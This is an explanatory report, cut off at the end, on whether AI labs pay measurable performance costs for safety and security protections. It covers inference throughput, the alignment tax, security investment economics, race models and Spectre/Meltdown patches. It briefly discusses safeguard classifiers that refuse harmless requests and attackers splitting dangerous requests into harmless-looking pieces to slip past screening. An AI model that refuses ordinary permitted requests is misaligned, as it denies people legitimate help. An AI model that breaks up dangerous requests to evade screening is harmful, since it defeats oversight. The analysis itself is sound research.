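# Will competing AI labs pay a measurable performance cost for safety and security?

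## What is a performance tax, and how is it measured?

A performance tax is the amount by which a protection slows an AI system, lowers the model's quality, or increases the computing, staff effort or time required, compared with the same system without it. The protection may be a safety measure, such as software that screens requests for dangerous content, or a security measure, such as encryption that stops a thief from copying the model. The tax ranges from almost nothing to a slowdown that customers notice.

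A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. Suppose one can switch on a protection that removes 10% of its throughput, the amount of work its computers complete per second. It would then have to buy more computers, serve fewer customers or make everyone wait longer, while rivals selling similar models without the protection would not. Whether the lab switches it on depends partly on how much money the 10% loss costs, which can vary widely.

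### How a model answers a request

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is the long computation that sets the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Many protections affect only training or only inference, so they can add less to a lab's total computing bill than they first appear to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's (2026) report on the company's stock-market filing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A protection that made inference for customers 11% more expensive would have raised the total bill by less than 4%.

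Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the entire prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, rereading those results at each step. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that the chip's computing speed limits prefill, while the speed of its memory limits decode. With a small model and answers of 128 tokens, decode took most of the time for prompts under about 2,000 tokens, and prefill took most of it for longer prompts. So a protection that slows only one phase will slow some customers' requests much more than others.

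Decode on its own leaves much of a chip's computing power unused, so serving software runs many requests together, which is called batching. In each short step, the chip advances every active request by one token (*Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads*, 2026). Bigger batches raise throughput, though by less and less, and make each user wait longer for each token. Operators therefore also track latency, the time a user waits, usually as the time to the first token and the time per token after it.

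### From lost throughput to extra hardware

A slowdown can be expressed as a throughput loss or as a cost overhead. Throughput loss is the fraction of throughput that a protection removes on the same hardware. Cost overhead is the extra computing needed to do the same work with the protection on, as a percentage of the unprotected amount. If a protection removes a fraction t of throughput, each chip does 1 − t of its former work, so the same work needs 1/(1 − t) times the hardware. The cost overhead is therefore 1/(1 − t) − 1, or t/(1 − t).

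| Throughput loss | Hardware for the same work | Cost overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 11.1% |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 25% |
| 39% | 1.64 times | 64% |
| 50% | 2 times | 100% |

A slowdown can be reported as the percentage drop in throughput or as the percentage increase in time for the same work. The two figures are close when the slowdown is small but differ considerably when it is large, and researchers use both, sometimes in the same paper. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the slowdown from confidential computing, which uses hardware encryption and isolation to keep data and weights unreadable to the machine's operator while in use. In one test, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, which the paper reports as a 1.50-times slowdown. In another, it fell from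 3,828 to 2,513, which the paper reports as 34.4%. Stated as a drop in throughput, the first result is 33.5%, slightly smaller than the second.

Now suppose the lab has 100,000 chips and customers keep 80,000 of them busy. With the 10% protection on, the same requests need 80,000/0.9, or about 88,900 chips. The additional 8,900 come from the idle chips, which uses up nearly half the lab's reserve. The lab can still serve every customer, so the immediate cost is electricity. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour and 700 watts a chip, about what Asad and Grunseid measured on a busy Nvidia B200, that comes to about $620 an hour.

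Suppose instead that every chip is sold out. The fleet does the work of 90,000 unprotected chips, so the lab turns away a tenth of its business. If a chip brings in $4 an hour (an illustrative figure), the lab loses $40,000 an hour in sales, more than sixty times the electricity bill in the idle case. The lab needs 11,111 more chips to recover those sales. Buying 10,000 would leave it 1% short, because the protection slows the new chips too. At a 20% loss, it would need 25,000 more.

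Late 2026 looks closer to the sold-out case. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), and *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from the big cloud providers. The analyst Nick Patience cited a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Those limits include the allowances in customers' plans, which depend partly on pricing, so the survey doesn't prove that the chips had run out. Even when customers don't need all of a lab's chips, the lab can give the spare ones to its researchers. Truly idle chips may therefore be rare at a company that uses most of its computing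 for research, and a protection can slow that research even if the company loses no sales.

Idle capacity also distorts measurements. In the 80,000-chip case, a lab that counted only completed requests would see no loss. The operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser gives a worse example in *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*. A change lowers throughput by 10% but raises processor use from 60% to 100%, so each unit of work takes 85% more processor time. The formula 1/(1 − t) holds only when the hardware is fully loaded both with and without the protection.

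### Costs that throughput leaves out

AI safety researchers call part of this cost the alignment tax. Alignment here means getting an AI system to try robustly to do what its operators want. The researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk, crediting the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" (quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*). *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system if there is no tax, whereas at the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its usefulness, leaving a choice between an unaligned AI and none.

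Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. The first is to pay it, by persuading individual companies to bear it or, as the EA Forum's entry adds, by helping groups coordinate to bear it together. The second is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align existing kinds with less loss. The same options apply to security, where a lab can accept the 10% loss or have its engineers try to reduce it to 2%.

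Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three in an essay from around the start of 2023, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax, in Leike's narrower sense, is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned version.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers.
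- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra inference computing needed to bring the aligned model back to its old level of performance, which expresses a loss of quality as a cost overhead. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike counts 40%, which assumes the four come after a discarded first attempt. If the first attempt is one of the four, the tax is 30%. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, though whether accepting the tax makes business sense depends on more than its size.

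The tax can also be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions, and raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Customers wanted the alignment training for its own sake. Leike added that this comparison left out content restrictions, which might have their own tax.

Refusals are the clearest case of such a tax. A safeguard classifier is a model or probe that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, including some harmless ones. The share of ordinary requests that it blocks is its refusal rate. Refusals barely reduce throughput, and may even increase it, since a refusal takes few tokens to write. Leike's conversion into computing also works poorly here, because extra computing can't get a customer the answer if the classifier blocks it every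 time. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. Leike called this only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

The throughput figure also excludes staff effort. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that most of this cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, the cost is proportionally larger for a small lab. The process can get faster with practice. It took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later took about three.

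### Why published figures disagree

Measurements of confidential computing show how widely the performance tax can vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported an overhead below 10% on Nvidia's H100 chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) reported 35.0% to 62.8% on the later H200. Asad and Grunseid ran real models on the newer B200 and measured throughput losses from roughly zero to about 48%.

Some of this variation comes from the workload. In both the H100 and the H200 tests, the overhead shrank as batches grew, because a roughly fixed delay was spread over more work. When Asad and Grunseid changed only the answer length, the loss fell from 14.4% at 256 tokens to about 1% at 2,048. They call the longer answers realistic, but *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median answer to real requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024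 was 8 tokens for coding and 41 for conversation. Models that reason at length or work as agents probably write far more than that now. A lab would need to know its own traffic to tell which end of the range applies to it.

The choice of baseline, the system a defence is compared with, can hide its overhead completely. *EnclaveX* describes a system that adds no overhead to inference, which is true relative to a machine already running in confidential mode. The 35.0% to 62.8% gap is between that machine and an ordinary one. For security research, the right baseline is usually the original system with default settings and no defences, according to van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) in *Benchmarking Crimes*. They checked 50 papers on security defences from leading conferences against a list of 22 benchmarking errors. The papers had an average of five errors each, and only one had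 none. They saw no evidence of cheating, but mentioned the pressure to get overhead below arbitrary thresholds such as 5%. Some of the errors, including the one about idle processors, almost always make a defence's overhead look smaller than it is.

Configuration may matter most. On a single chip, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34% to 39% with the standard version of one serving program, but typically around 1% or less with patched software and better settings. A lab with good engineers will get close to the lower figure, but its staff will have to spend time on the patching and tuning, so some of Leike's performance tax becomes a development tax. Agrawal and colleagues warn about the opposite problem, where researchers tune their own system carefully and leave the one they compare it with on default settings.

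A fair comparison changes only the protection. It keeps the hardware, the model, the mix of requests and the number of simultaneous users the same, loads the chips fully, and puts equal effort into tuning both sides. It also reports latency separately, since averages can hide a delay. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two users each wait ten seconds before their answers start. The total time averages 1.02 seconds per token for a 10-token answer, but 0.03 seconds per token for a 1,000-token answer.

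Asad and Grunseid came close to this standard by testing the same disks and chips twice, changing only the confidential mode. Even so, an early run without a clean restart showed a loss of 16% when the true figure was 2%. Single runs also varied by about two percentage points either way, which is as large as the 1–3% tax they were measuring. They ran their main eight-chip test five times in each mode and took the median. They did this twice and got losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

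## When does paying the cost make business sense?

A company that cares only about profit should accept a protection when:

cost of the protection < expected loss it avoids for itself + extra revenue it brings in, after the cost of serving the extra customers

The expected loss is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its cost to the company. A 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss is therefore an expected loss of $400 million a year.

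Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on inference, earns $20 billion from it, and would lose $20 billion if someone stole its model weights. These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the AI research group Epoch AI. If less than a third of that still goes to serving customers, Anthropic's yearly inference bill is below about $13 billion.

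The last two columns of the table show what each protection would have to achieve to pay for itself, either by preventing theft alone or by attracting customers alone.

| Cost overhead | Yearly cost | Required fall in the yearly chance of theft | Required extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | 0.5 percentage points | $0.2 billion (1%) |
| 10% | $1 billion | 5 points | $2.2 billion (11%) |
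| 24% | $2.4 billion | 12 points | $6.3 billion (32%) |

A 1% overhead is easy to justify on either ground. Preventing theft justifies a 24% overhead on its own only if the lab thinks thieves would otherwise have at least a 12% chance of succeeding each year. The table also assumes that the lab can buy more chips. If it can't, a 10% overhead cuts its throughput by 9.1% and costs it $1.8 billion in sales instead of $1 billion in hardware.

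A safer model could bring in much more revenue. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs related to its safety, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This result depends on the assumption that the businesses are all alike. The provider can also charge more only if its customers can tell which model is safer.

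### How much security is worth buying?

The inequality applies to a protection that a lab can only adopt or reject. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend on security when it can choose any amount.

Let L be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an extra z lowers the probability of success to S(z). The net benefit is (v − S(z))L − z, and the company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens when −S′(z)L = 1. Gordon and Loeb assume that extra spending always helps, with diminishing returns, but never makes the information perfectly safe.

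To get a number, they had to choose specific formulas for S. One was S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. With β = 1, the best amount to spend is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. As a share of the expected loss vL, this is (√x − 1)/x, where x = αvL, which peaks at 25% when x = 4. For other values of β, the maximum share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is about 30% at β = 2 and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. The other formula was S(z) = v^(αz + 1). The share is then ln(x)/x, where x is now −αvL ln v, and its maximum is exactly 1/e.

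In both cases, the company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss, and usually much less. If that rule applied to the illustrative lab, spending $1 billion on security would make sense only if the expected loss were at least $2.7 billion, which means at least a 14% yearly chance of losing the $20 billion. Spending $2.4 billion would require at least a 33% chance.

The rule often won't apply, though, because many protections for AI are mostly all-or-nothing. If confidential computing costs $1 billion and eliminates an expected loss of $1.5 billion, the lab should adopt it, even though the cost is 67% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result holds only if there are no fixed costs.

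"The Economics of Information Security Investment" also finds that the most vulnerable information isn't always the most worth protecting. In one example, which assumes a particular relationship between spending and risk and a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only when an attack would have between about a 10% and 70% chance of succeeding without it. Above that range, protection costs more than it saves. By the same logic, a lab might spend nothing on keeping its weights from a foreign intelligence service if it thought the service would almost certainly get them despite any affordable defence.

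Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a limit for every S that met their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it isn't. It uses the example of a threat that can be removed completely by spending a finite sum b, with S(z) = v(1 − z/b)^k. The largest share worth spending is ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1), which approaches 50% as k falls to 2. The formula fits the original conditions after a small change that keeps the risk from ever quite reaching zero. If a technical requirement about smoothness is also dropped, k can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100%.

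Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the 37% limit holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Security spending doesn't always meet this condition. Closing nine of the ten ways into a data centre may barely slow an attacker who needs only one, so closing the last can reduce the risk most.

Attackers also respond to defences, which the original model leaves out. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) let the attacker choose how many times to try, given the cost of each attempt and the gain from success. If each attempt is unlikely enough to work, attacking stops being profitable and the attacker gives up, which makes heavy spending more attractive to the defender. In one illustration where a breach costs 10 units,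 the defender's cheapest option is to spend 6.9 units and deter the attacker completely, whereas the optimal spending under Gordon and Loeb's formula is 1.7.

The University of Maryland's business school still presented 37% as a benchmark for executives in September 2026 (Maryland Smith Research (2026)). The figure seems a poor guide for frontier labs. Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was not meant for national assets or for catastrophic losses, where a cautious company would spend more. Their model also includes only the company's own losses.

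### When other people bear the loss

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that poor security results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless and fraud eventually reached epidemic levels. American banks, which had more to lose from fraud, had much less of it and spent less on security because they used the money more effectively. Banking in these countries differed in other ways too, so liability may not explain the whole difference.

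Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian on attacks in which criminals take over many home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Varian observed that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the person making the choice.

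The inequality includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a protection prevents $3 billion a year in expected harm, and the illustrative lab would bear a fifth of that harm, or $600 million. If the protection doesn't affect sales, the lab accepts it at a 1% overhead but rejects it at 10%, even though society would still be $2 billion better off with it at the higher overhead. Fines can make the lab bear more of the harm.

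A lab's share of the harm depends on the kind of failure. If thieves steal its model weights, the lab loses some of its lead over competitors, but other losses fall on the victims of cyberattacks carried out with the stolen model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which harms them in ways that aren't reflected in the cost of the product.

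Customers may not reward better security even when they care about it. Anderson compares security products to a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so mostly bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers of AI services face a similar problem, because they can easily compare speed and price but can't easily check how well a lab guards its model weights.

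Anderson thought that being early made this worse. In markets where one product tends to win, it can be rational to follow what Anderson called the Microsoft philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version ...".

However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, but to neglect research on catastrophic risks. That fits the inequality, since customers notice frequent failures and may leave, whereas a rare disaster would mostly harm other people.

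### What happens in a race

Externalities would be a problem even for a monopolist. A lab with rivals also risks losing the lead if it slows down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) as a race between n teams to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so safety reduces its speed, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

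In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en), where no team wants to change its choice. If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

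Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

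More teams, higher stakes, and more information all raise the risk here. Information matters because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. However, adding teams can lower the risk if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win.

The most useful variable for thinking about a performance tax may be µ, which measures how much labs' capabilities differ compared with the performance lost to complete safety. A 1% overhead corresponds to a high µ because it is small next to the differences between most labs' models, and it will rarely decide which lab leads, though a 24% overhead might. The model predicts that even in a fierce race labs will accept protections with low overhead but skimp on those with high overhead, especially when the leaders are close.

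Several of its assumptions don't fit AI labs well, including that there is one race with one winner. Labs release models every few months and share the market. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a game with many rounds. Two teams divide a fixed benefit each round in proportion to their speed, so if the unsafe team is 10% faster, it gets 52.4% and the safe team 47.6%. Losing 2.4 percentage points a round is much easier to accept than losing everything, though the loss may grow if a lab spends its profits on getting faster.

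In the original model, a disaster also hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In reality, a leak or a theft usually hurts the careless lab more than its competitors, which gives labs a reason to be careful. The model leaves out this incentive, along with regulators and customers who prefer safer products. Safety also always slows a team down in the model, but the training that made InstructGPT follow instructions made it more popular too.

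Secrecy may help when teams make one choice in isolation, but it may hurt when labs can respond to one another over time and are trying to keep an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms repeatedly choose whether to race or pause while safety research catches up. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if their capabilities are not too far above what safety research can handle, and both race if the gap is larger. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pausing, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race. A firm can hardly respond to a rival's progress if it can't see it. According to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain in a two-firm race of this kind.

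There is some evidence that people behave as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. An idealised game may not show how companies behave, but lab employees describe their own position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The petition acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing down alone. It concerned slowing AI development as a whole, though, which would set a lab back far more than a 10% overhead.

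### Can a lab confine the cost to risky requests?

One reply to the race argument is that a lab needn't spend extra compute protecting every request. If protecting a fraction f of its computing workload takes m times the normal compute, the total overhead is f(m − 1). Using 100 times the normal compute on 0.1% of the workload adds only 9.9% to the total. The lab could use that extra compute to run many more checks, or to run a slower model that it trusts more.

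The result depends heavily on f, the fraction of the work that gets the treatment. Applying the same treatment to 1% of the work adds 99% to the bill. f must be measured as a share of computing rather than requests, because agents that work for hours may make up a small share of requests but a large share of the computing. These agents are probably also among the riskier uses.

The lab also has to screen every request to find the risky ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, all requests are the same size, and the screen catches every dangerous one but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The screen then sends about 1.01% of requests for special treatment, almost all of them harmless, and the overhead is 100%. If it flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, the overhead falls to about 11%. Most of the saving therefore comes from accurate screening, which a lab can improve by following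 a quick check with a more careful one. Attackers will also try to make dangerous requests look ordinary, such as by splitting them into harmless-looking pieces.

This approach suits protections against misuse, because only some requests are dangerous. It works less well for protecting weights, because a lab uses the same weights for harmless and dangerous requests, and a thief needs only one unprotected copy. A lab could keep its most capable model on a small, heavily protected group of machines, but it could then sell less access to that model.

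### Do falling prices absorb the cost?

Another reply is that AI is getting cheaper so quickly that customers will hardly notice the overhead. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At a steady rate, falling prices would cancel an overhead h in 365 × ln(1 + h)/ln(13) days, which is about 14 days for a 10% overhead and just over 30 days for 24%.

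The price of a given level of AI performance falls at widely varying rates. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold a year at the top of Epoch AI's range.

| Yearly fall in price | Days to cancel 10% | Days to cancel 24% |
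|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 30 | 67 |
| 4.7-fold | 22 | 51 |
| 13-fold | 14 | 31 |
| 75-fold | 8 | 18 |
| 1,000-fold | 5 | 11 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a customer who waits a month can buy the protected model for what the unprotected one costs today, so a 10% overhead looks minor to anyone comparing this year's AI with last year's.

But costs also fall for a rival without the protection. If both labs' costs fall 13-fold in a year, a task that cost the unprotected lab $1.00 and the protected lab $1.10 will then cost them 7.7 cents and 8.5 cents. The protected lab will still be 10% more expensive and 14 days behind, but only on the price of a given level of performance. An overhead on inference needn't delay the lab's next model unless it takes chips away from research.

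The total bill may not shrink either, because usage is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year. If the illustrative lab's inference spending grew at that rate, a 10% overhead would cost it $1 billion this year and $4 billion the next. Prices may also be falling faster than the lab's costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition and better technology bring the price down. Losing that premium shrinks a lab's margin and leaves it less money to spend on protection.

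The calculation also assumes that the cost of the protection falls as fast as the cost of the model. That is plausible for encryption that slows every computation by the same percentage, or for a safeguard classifier that improves along with other AI, but less so for human review. If a lab spends 0.1 cents per request on reviewers and 1 cent on computing, review adds 10% to the computing cost. After a 13-fold fall in the cost of computing, the same reviewers would add 130%.

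## What did companies do when the Spectre and Meltdown patches slowed their computers?

On 3 January 2018, researchers published details of Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let one program read another's data on the same computer. Together, they affected processors from every major maker. Nobody could replace all those chips, so operating-system developers and cloud companies blocked the attacks with software, much of which made computers slower. Users could switch most of it off, so what companies have done since then shows how much speed they will give up for security when they have a choice.

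### How the flaws leak data

A processor would waste much of its time if it always waited for data to arrive from memory. So when its next step depends on data it doesn't have yet, it predicts the outcome from past behaviour and carries on working, which engineers call speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor throws the results away, but data it fetched along the way stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can work out what is in the cache by timing how long reads take.

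*Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) explains how an attacker exploits speculative execution in the first variant of Spectre. The victim's program checks that a position is inside a list before reading from it. The attacker calls the program many times with valid positions, so the processor predicts that the check will pass. The attacker then supplies a position far outside the list. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret from that position and uses it to choose a second item to fetch. When the check fails, the processor discards the secret, but the second item stays in the cache, and its location reveals the secret.

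The second variant misdirects indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. Meltdown affected Intel processors and some from IBM and Arm. It let an ordinary program speculatively read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has access to everything on the machine. Researchers later found many related flaws. Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) leaks data from small buffers inside the processor, and L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) can leak cached data from one virtual machine to another.

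All these attacks require the attacker's code to run on the same physical machine as the victim. A cloud server that rents space to strangers and a browser that runs code from any website are therefore both exposed. A company's server that runs only the company's own software is much less exposed.

### What extra work each fix adds

Most of the fixes add work each time the processor crosses a security boundary. The most common crossing is a system call, in which a program calls the kernel to perform a task such as reading a file.

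Page tables are the maps a processor uses to find data in memory. Before 2018, a program's map included the kernel's memory, marked as off limits. Page-table isolation, the fix for Meltdown, removes the kernel's memory from that map, so the processor has to switch maps each time it enters or leaves the kernel. A retpoline replaces each indirect branch with a longer sequence of instructions that prevents the processor from speculatively jumping to a destination the attacker has chosen. Whenever the kernel returns control to a program, buffer clearing empties the buffers that MDS exploits.

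Clearing doesn't help if the attacker is running on the same core as the victim at the same time. Hyper-threading allows this because it lets one core run two threads at once, sharing the core's internal parts. The simplest complete fix is to disable hyper-threading.

Behrens measured how many cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) these fixes took and listed which ones Linux turned on by default for affected chips.

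| Fix | Flaw | Extra work | Cost | Linux default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page-table isolation | Meltdown | Switch maps on entering and leaving the kernel | 191–206 cycles per switch | On |
| Retpoline | Spectre variant 2 | Longer sequence for each indirect branch | 13–50 cycles per branch | On, unless the chip has a cheaper built-in fix |
| Buffer clearing | MDS | Empty buffers on each return from the kernel | 458–610 cycles per return | On |
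| Disabling hyper-threading | MDS | Run one thread per core instead of two | Depends on the workload | Off |
| Disabling store bypass | Speculative Store Bypass | Stop passing recent writes directly to later reads | Up to 34% | Off for most programs |

Each crossing adds a fixed delay, so the overhead depends on how often a program crosses. On Intel's Broadwell chip, which runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second, two map switches take 412 cycles. A program therefore loses about 0.2% of a core's time if it makes 10,000 system calls a second on that core, and 17% if it makes a million, not counting any buffer clearing.

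### Which programs slowed down?

Behrens ran the same tests on eight processors, five from Intel and three from AMD, released between 2014 and 2021. On each machine, Behrens started with the default protections on and turned them off one after another to measure how much each slowed the machine, repeating the tests until the averages were precise. The machines differed in clock speed, number of cores and much else, so Behrens mainly compared results from the same machine.

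The patches slowed LEBench, a set of tests that stress the operating system, by over 30% on the older Intel chips and under 3% on the newest. On Octane 2, a test of JavaScript (the language of web pages) run in the Firefox browser, the slowdown stayed between 15% and 25% across the chip generations. Three programs that mostly calculate and rarely call the operating system's kernel usually ran within 0.5% of their unpatched speed.

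The patches' overhead on LEBench fell because Intel changed its chips. On older chips, most of the overhead came from page-table isolation and buffer clearing, the fixes for Meltdown and MDS. The newest chips aren't vulnerable to either attack, so Linux skips both fixes. Behrens found that avoiding slow fixes in this way reduced overhead much more than making them faster did.

JavaScript performance did not recover in the same way. Firefox has to run untrusted code from websites, so before every array access it adds an instruction that resets an out-of-range position to zero. This adds about 4% overhead, and a similar precaution for objects adds about 6%. Both guard against the first variant of Spectre, which exploits the ordinary prediction that makes processors fast, and even the newest chips were still vulnerable to it. Another part of the overhead came from Linux automatically disabling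 store bypass for sandboxed programs such as Firefox, which it stopped doing in version 5.16, released in January 2022. So some of the browser's 20% overhead has probably disappeared because developers dropped a protection, not because the hardware improved.

Behrens says that surveys by Phoronix, a website that benchmarks Linux, found the same pattern. In *The Performance Cost of Software-based Security Mitigations*, Bowen and Lupo (2020) used Phoronix's test software to run 47 tests in virtual machines on a desktop with an Intel Haswell i5-4690K. They ran the tests with the default fixes on and then off, and report differences of up to 200% in one part of the paper and up to three orders of magnitude in another. Both figures could describe the same result if they divided each difference by the average of the two scores, since that measure can't exceed 200%.

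Benchmarks like these deliberately stress the worst cases. Brendan Gregg, an engineer at Netflix, tried to predict the effect on real services in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018). He found that page-table isolation alone could add an overhead of anywhere from 1% to over 800%. The top figure has to be an increase in running time, equivalent to a throughput loss of about 89%, and it came from a test program that did little except make system calls. A database test with 75,000 system calls a second on each processor slowed by 5%. At that rate of calls, switching page tables on a Broadwell chip would take only about 1.3% of the time. Much of the rest of the slowdown probably occurred because switching makes the processor repeat memory address lookups it had already done.

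Many Netflix services made fewer than 10,000 calls a second per processor. Gregg expected the patch to slow the company's cloud systems by 0.1% to 6%, and by less than 2% after tuning. In one test resembling a moderately busy server, the slowdown was 2.1% on older versions of Linux and 0.5% on a newer version that used a processor feature to avoid repeated lookups. Storing memory in larger blocks turned the loss into a 3% gain, but Netflix could have made that change without the patch.

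The monitoring company Datadog had data on millions of processor cores. In *The Meltdown/Spectre saga* (Kappel and Matson, 2018), it reported that starting on 3 January, time spent in the kernel rose by an average of less than 1% of total processor capacity, and by 4% to 5% for machines in the 99th percentile of kernel use. Nine days later the average was back to normal, presumably because updates had fixed problems in the first patches. These figures measure processor time instead of completed requests, so they include the extra processor time even on machines with idle capacity. They exclude any slowdown outside the kernel, including some of the repeated lookups that Gregg measured.

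The patches slowed older computers more. In January 2018, Microsoft's *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems* reported single-digit percentage slowdowns on 2016-era PCs running Windows 10, which Microsoft didn't expect most users to notice. On PCs from 2015 or earlier running Windows 7 or 8, it expected most users to notice a slowdown. These versions of Windows enter the kernel more often, for instance to draw fonts.

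### How the cloud companies responded

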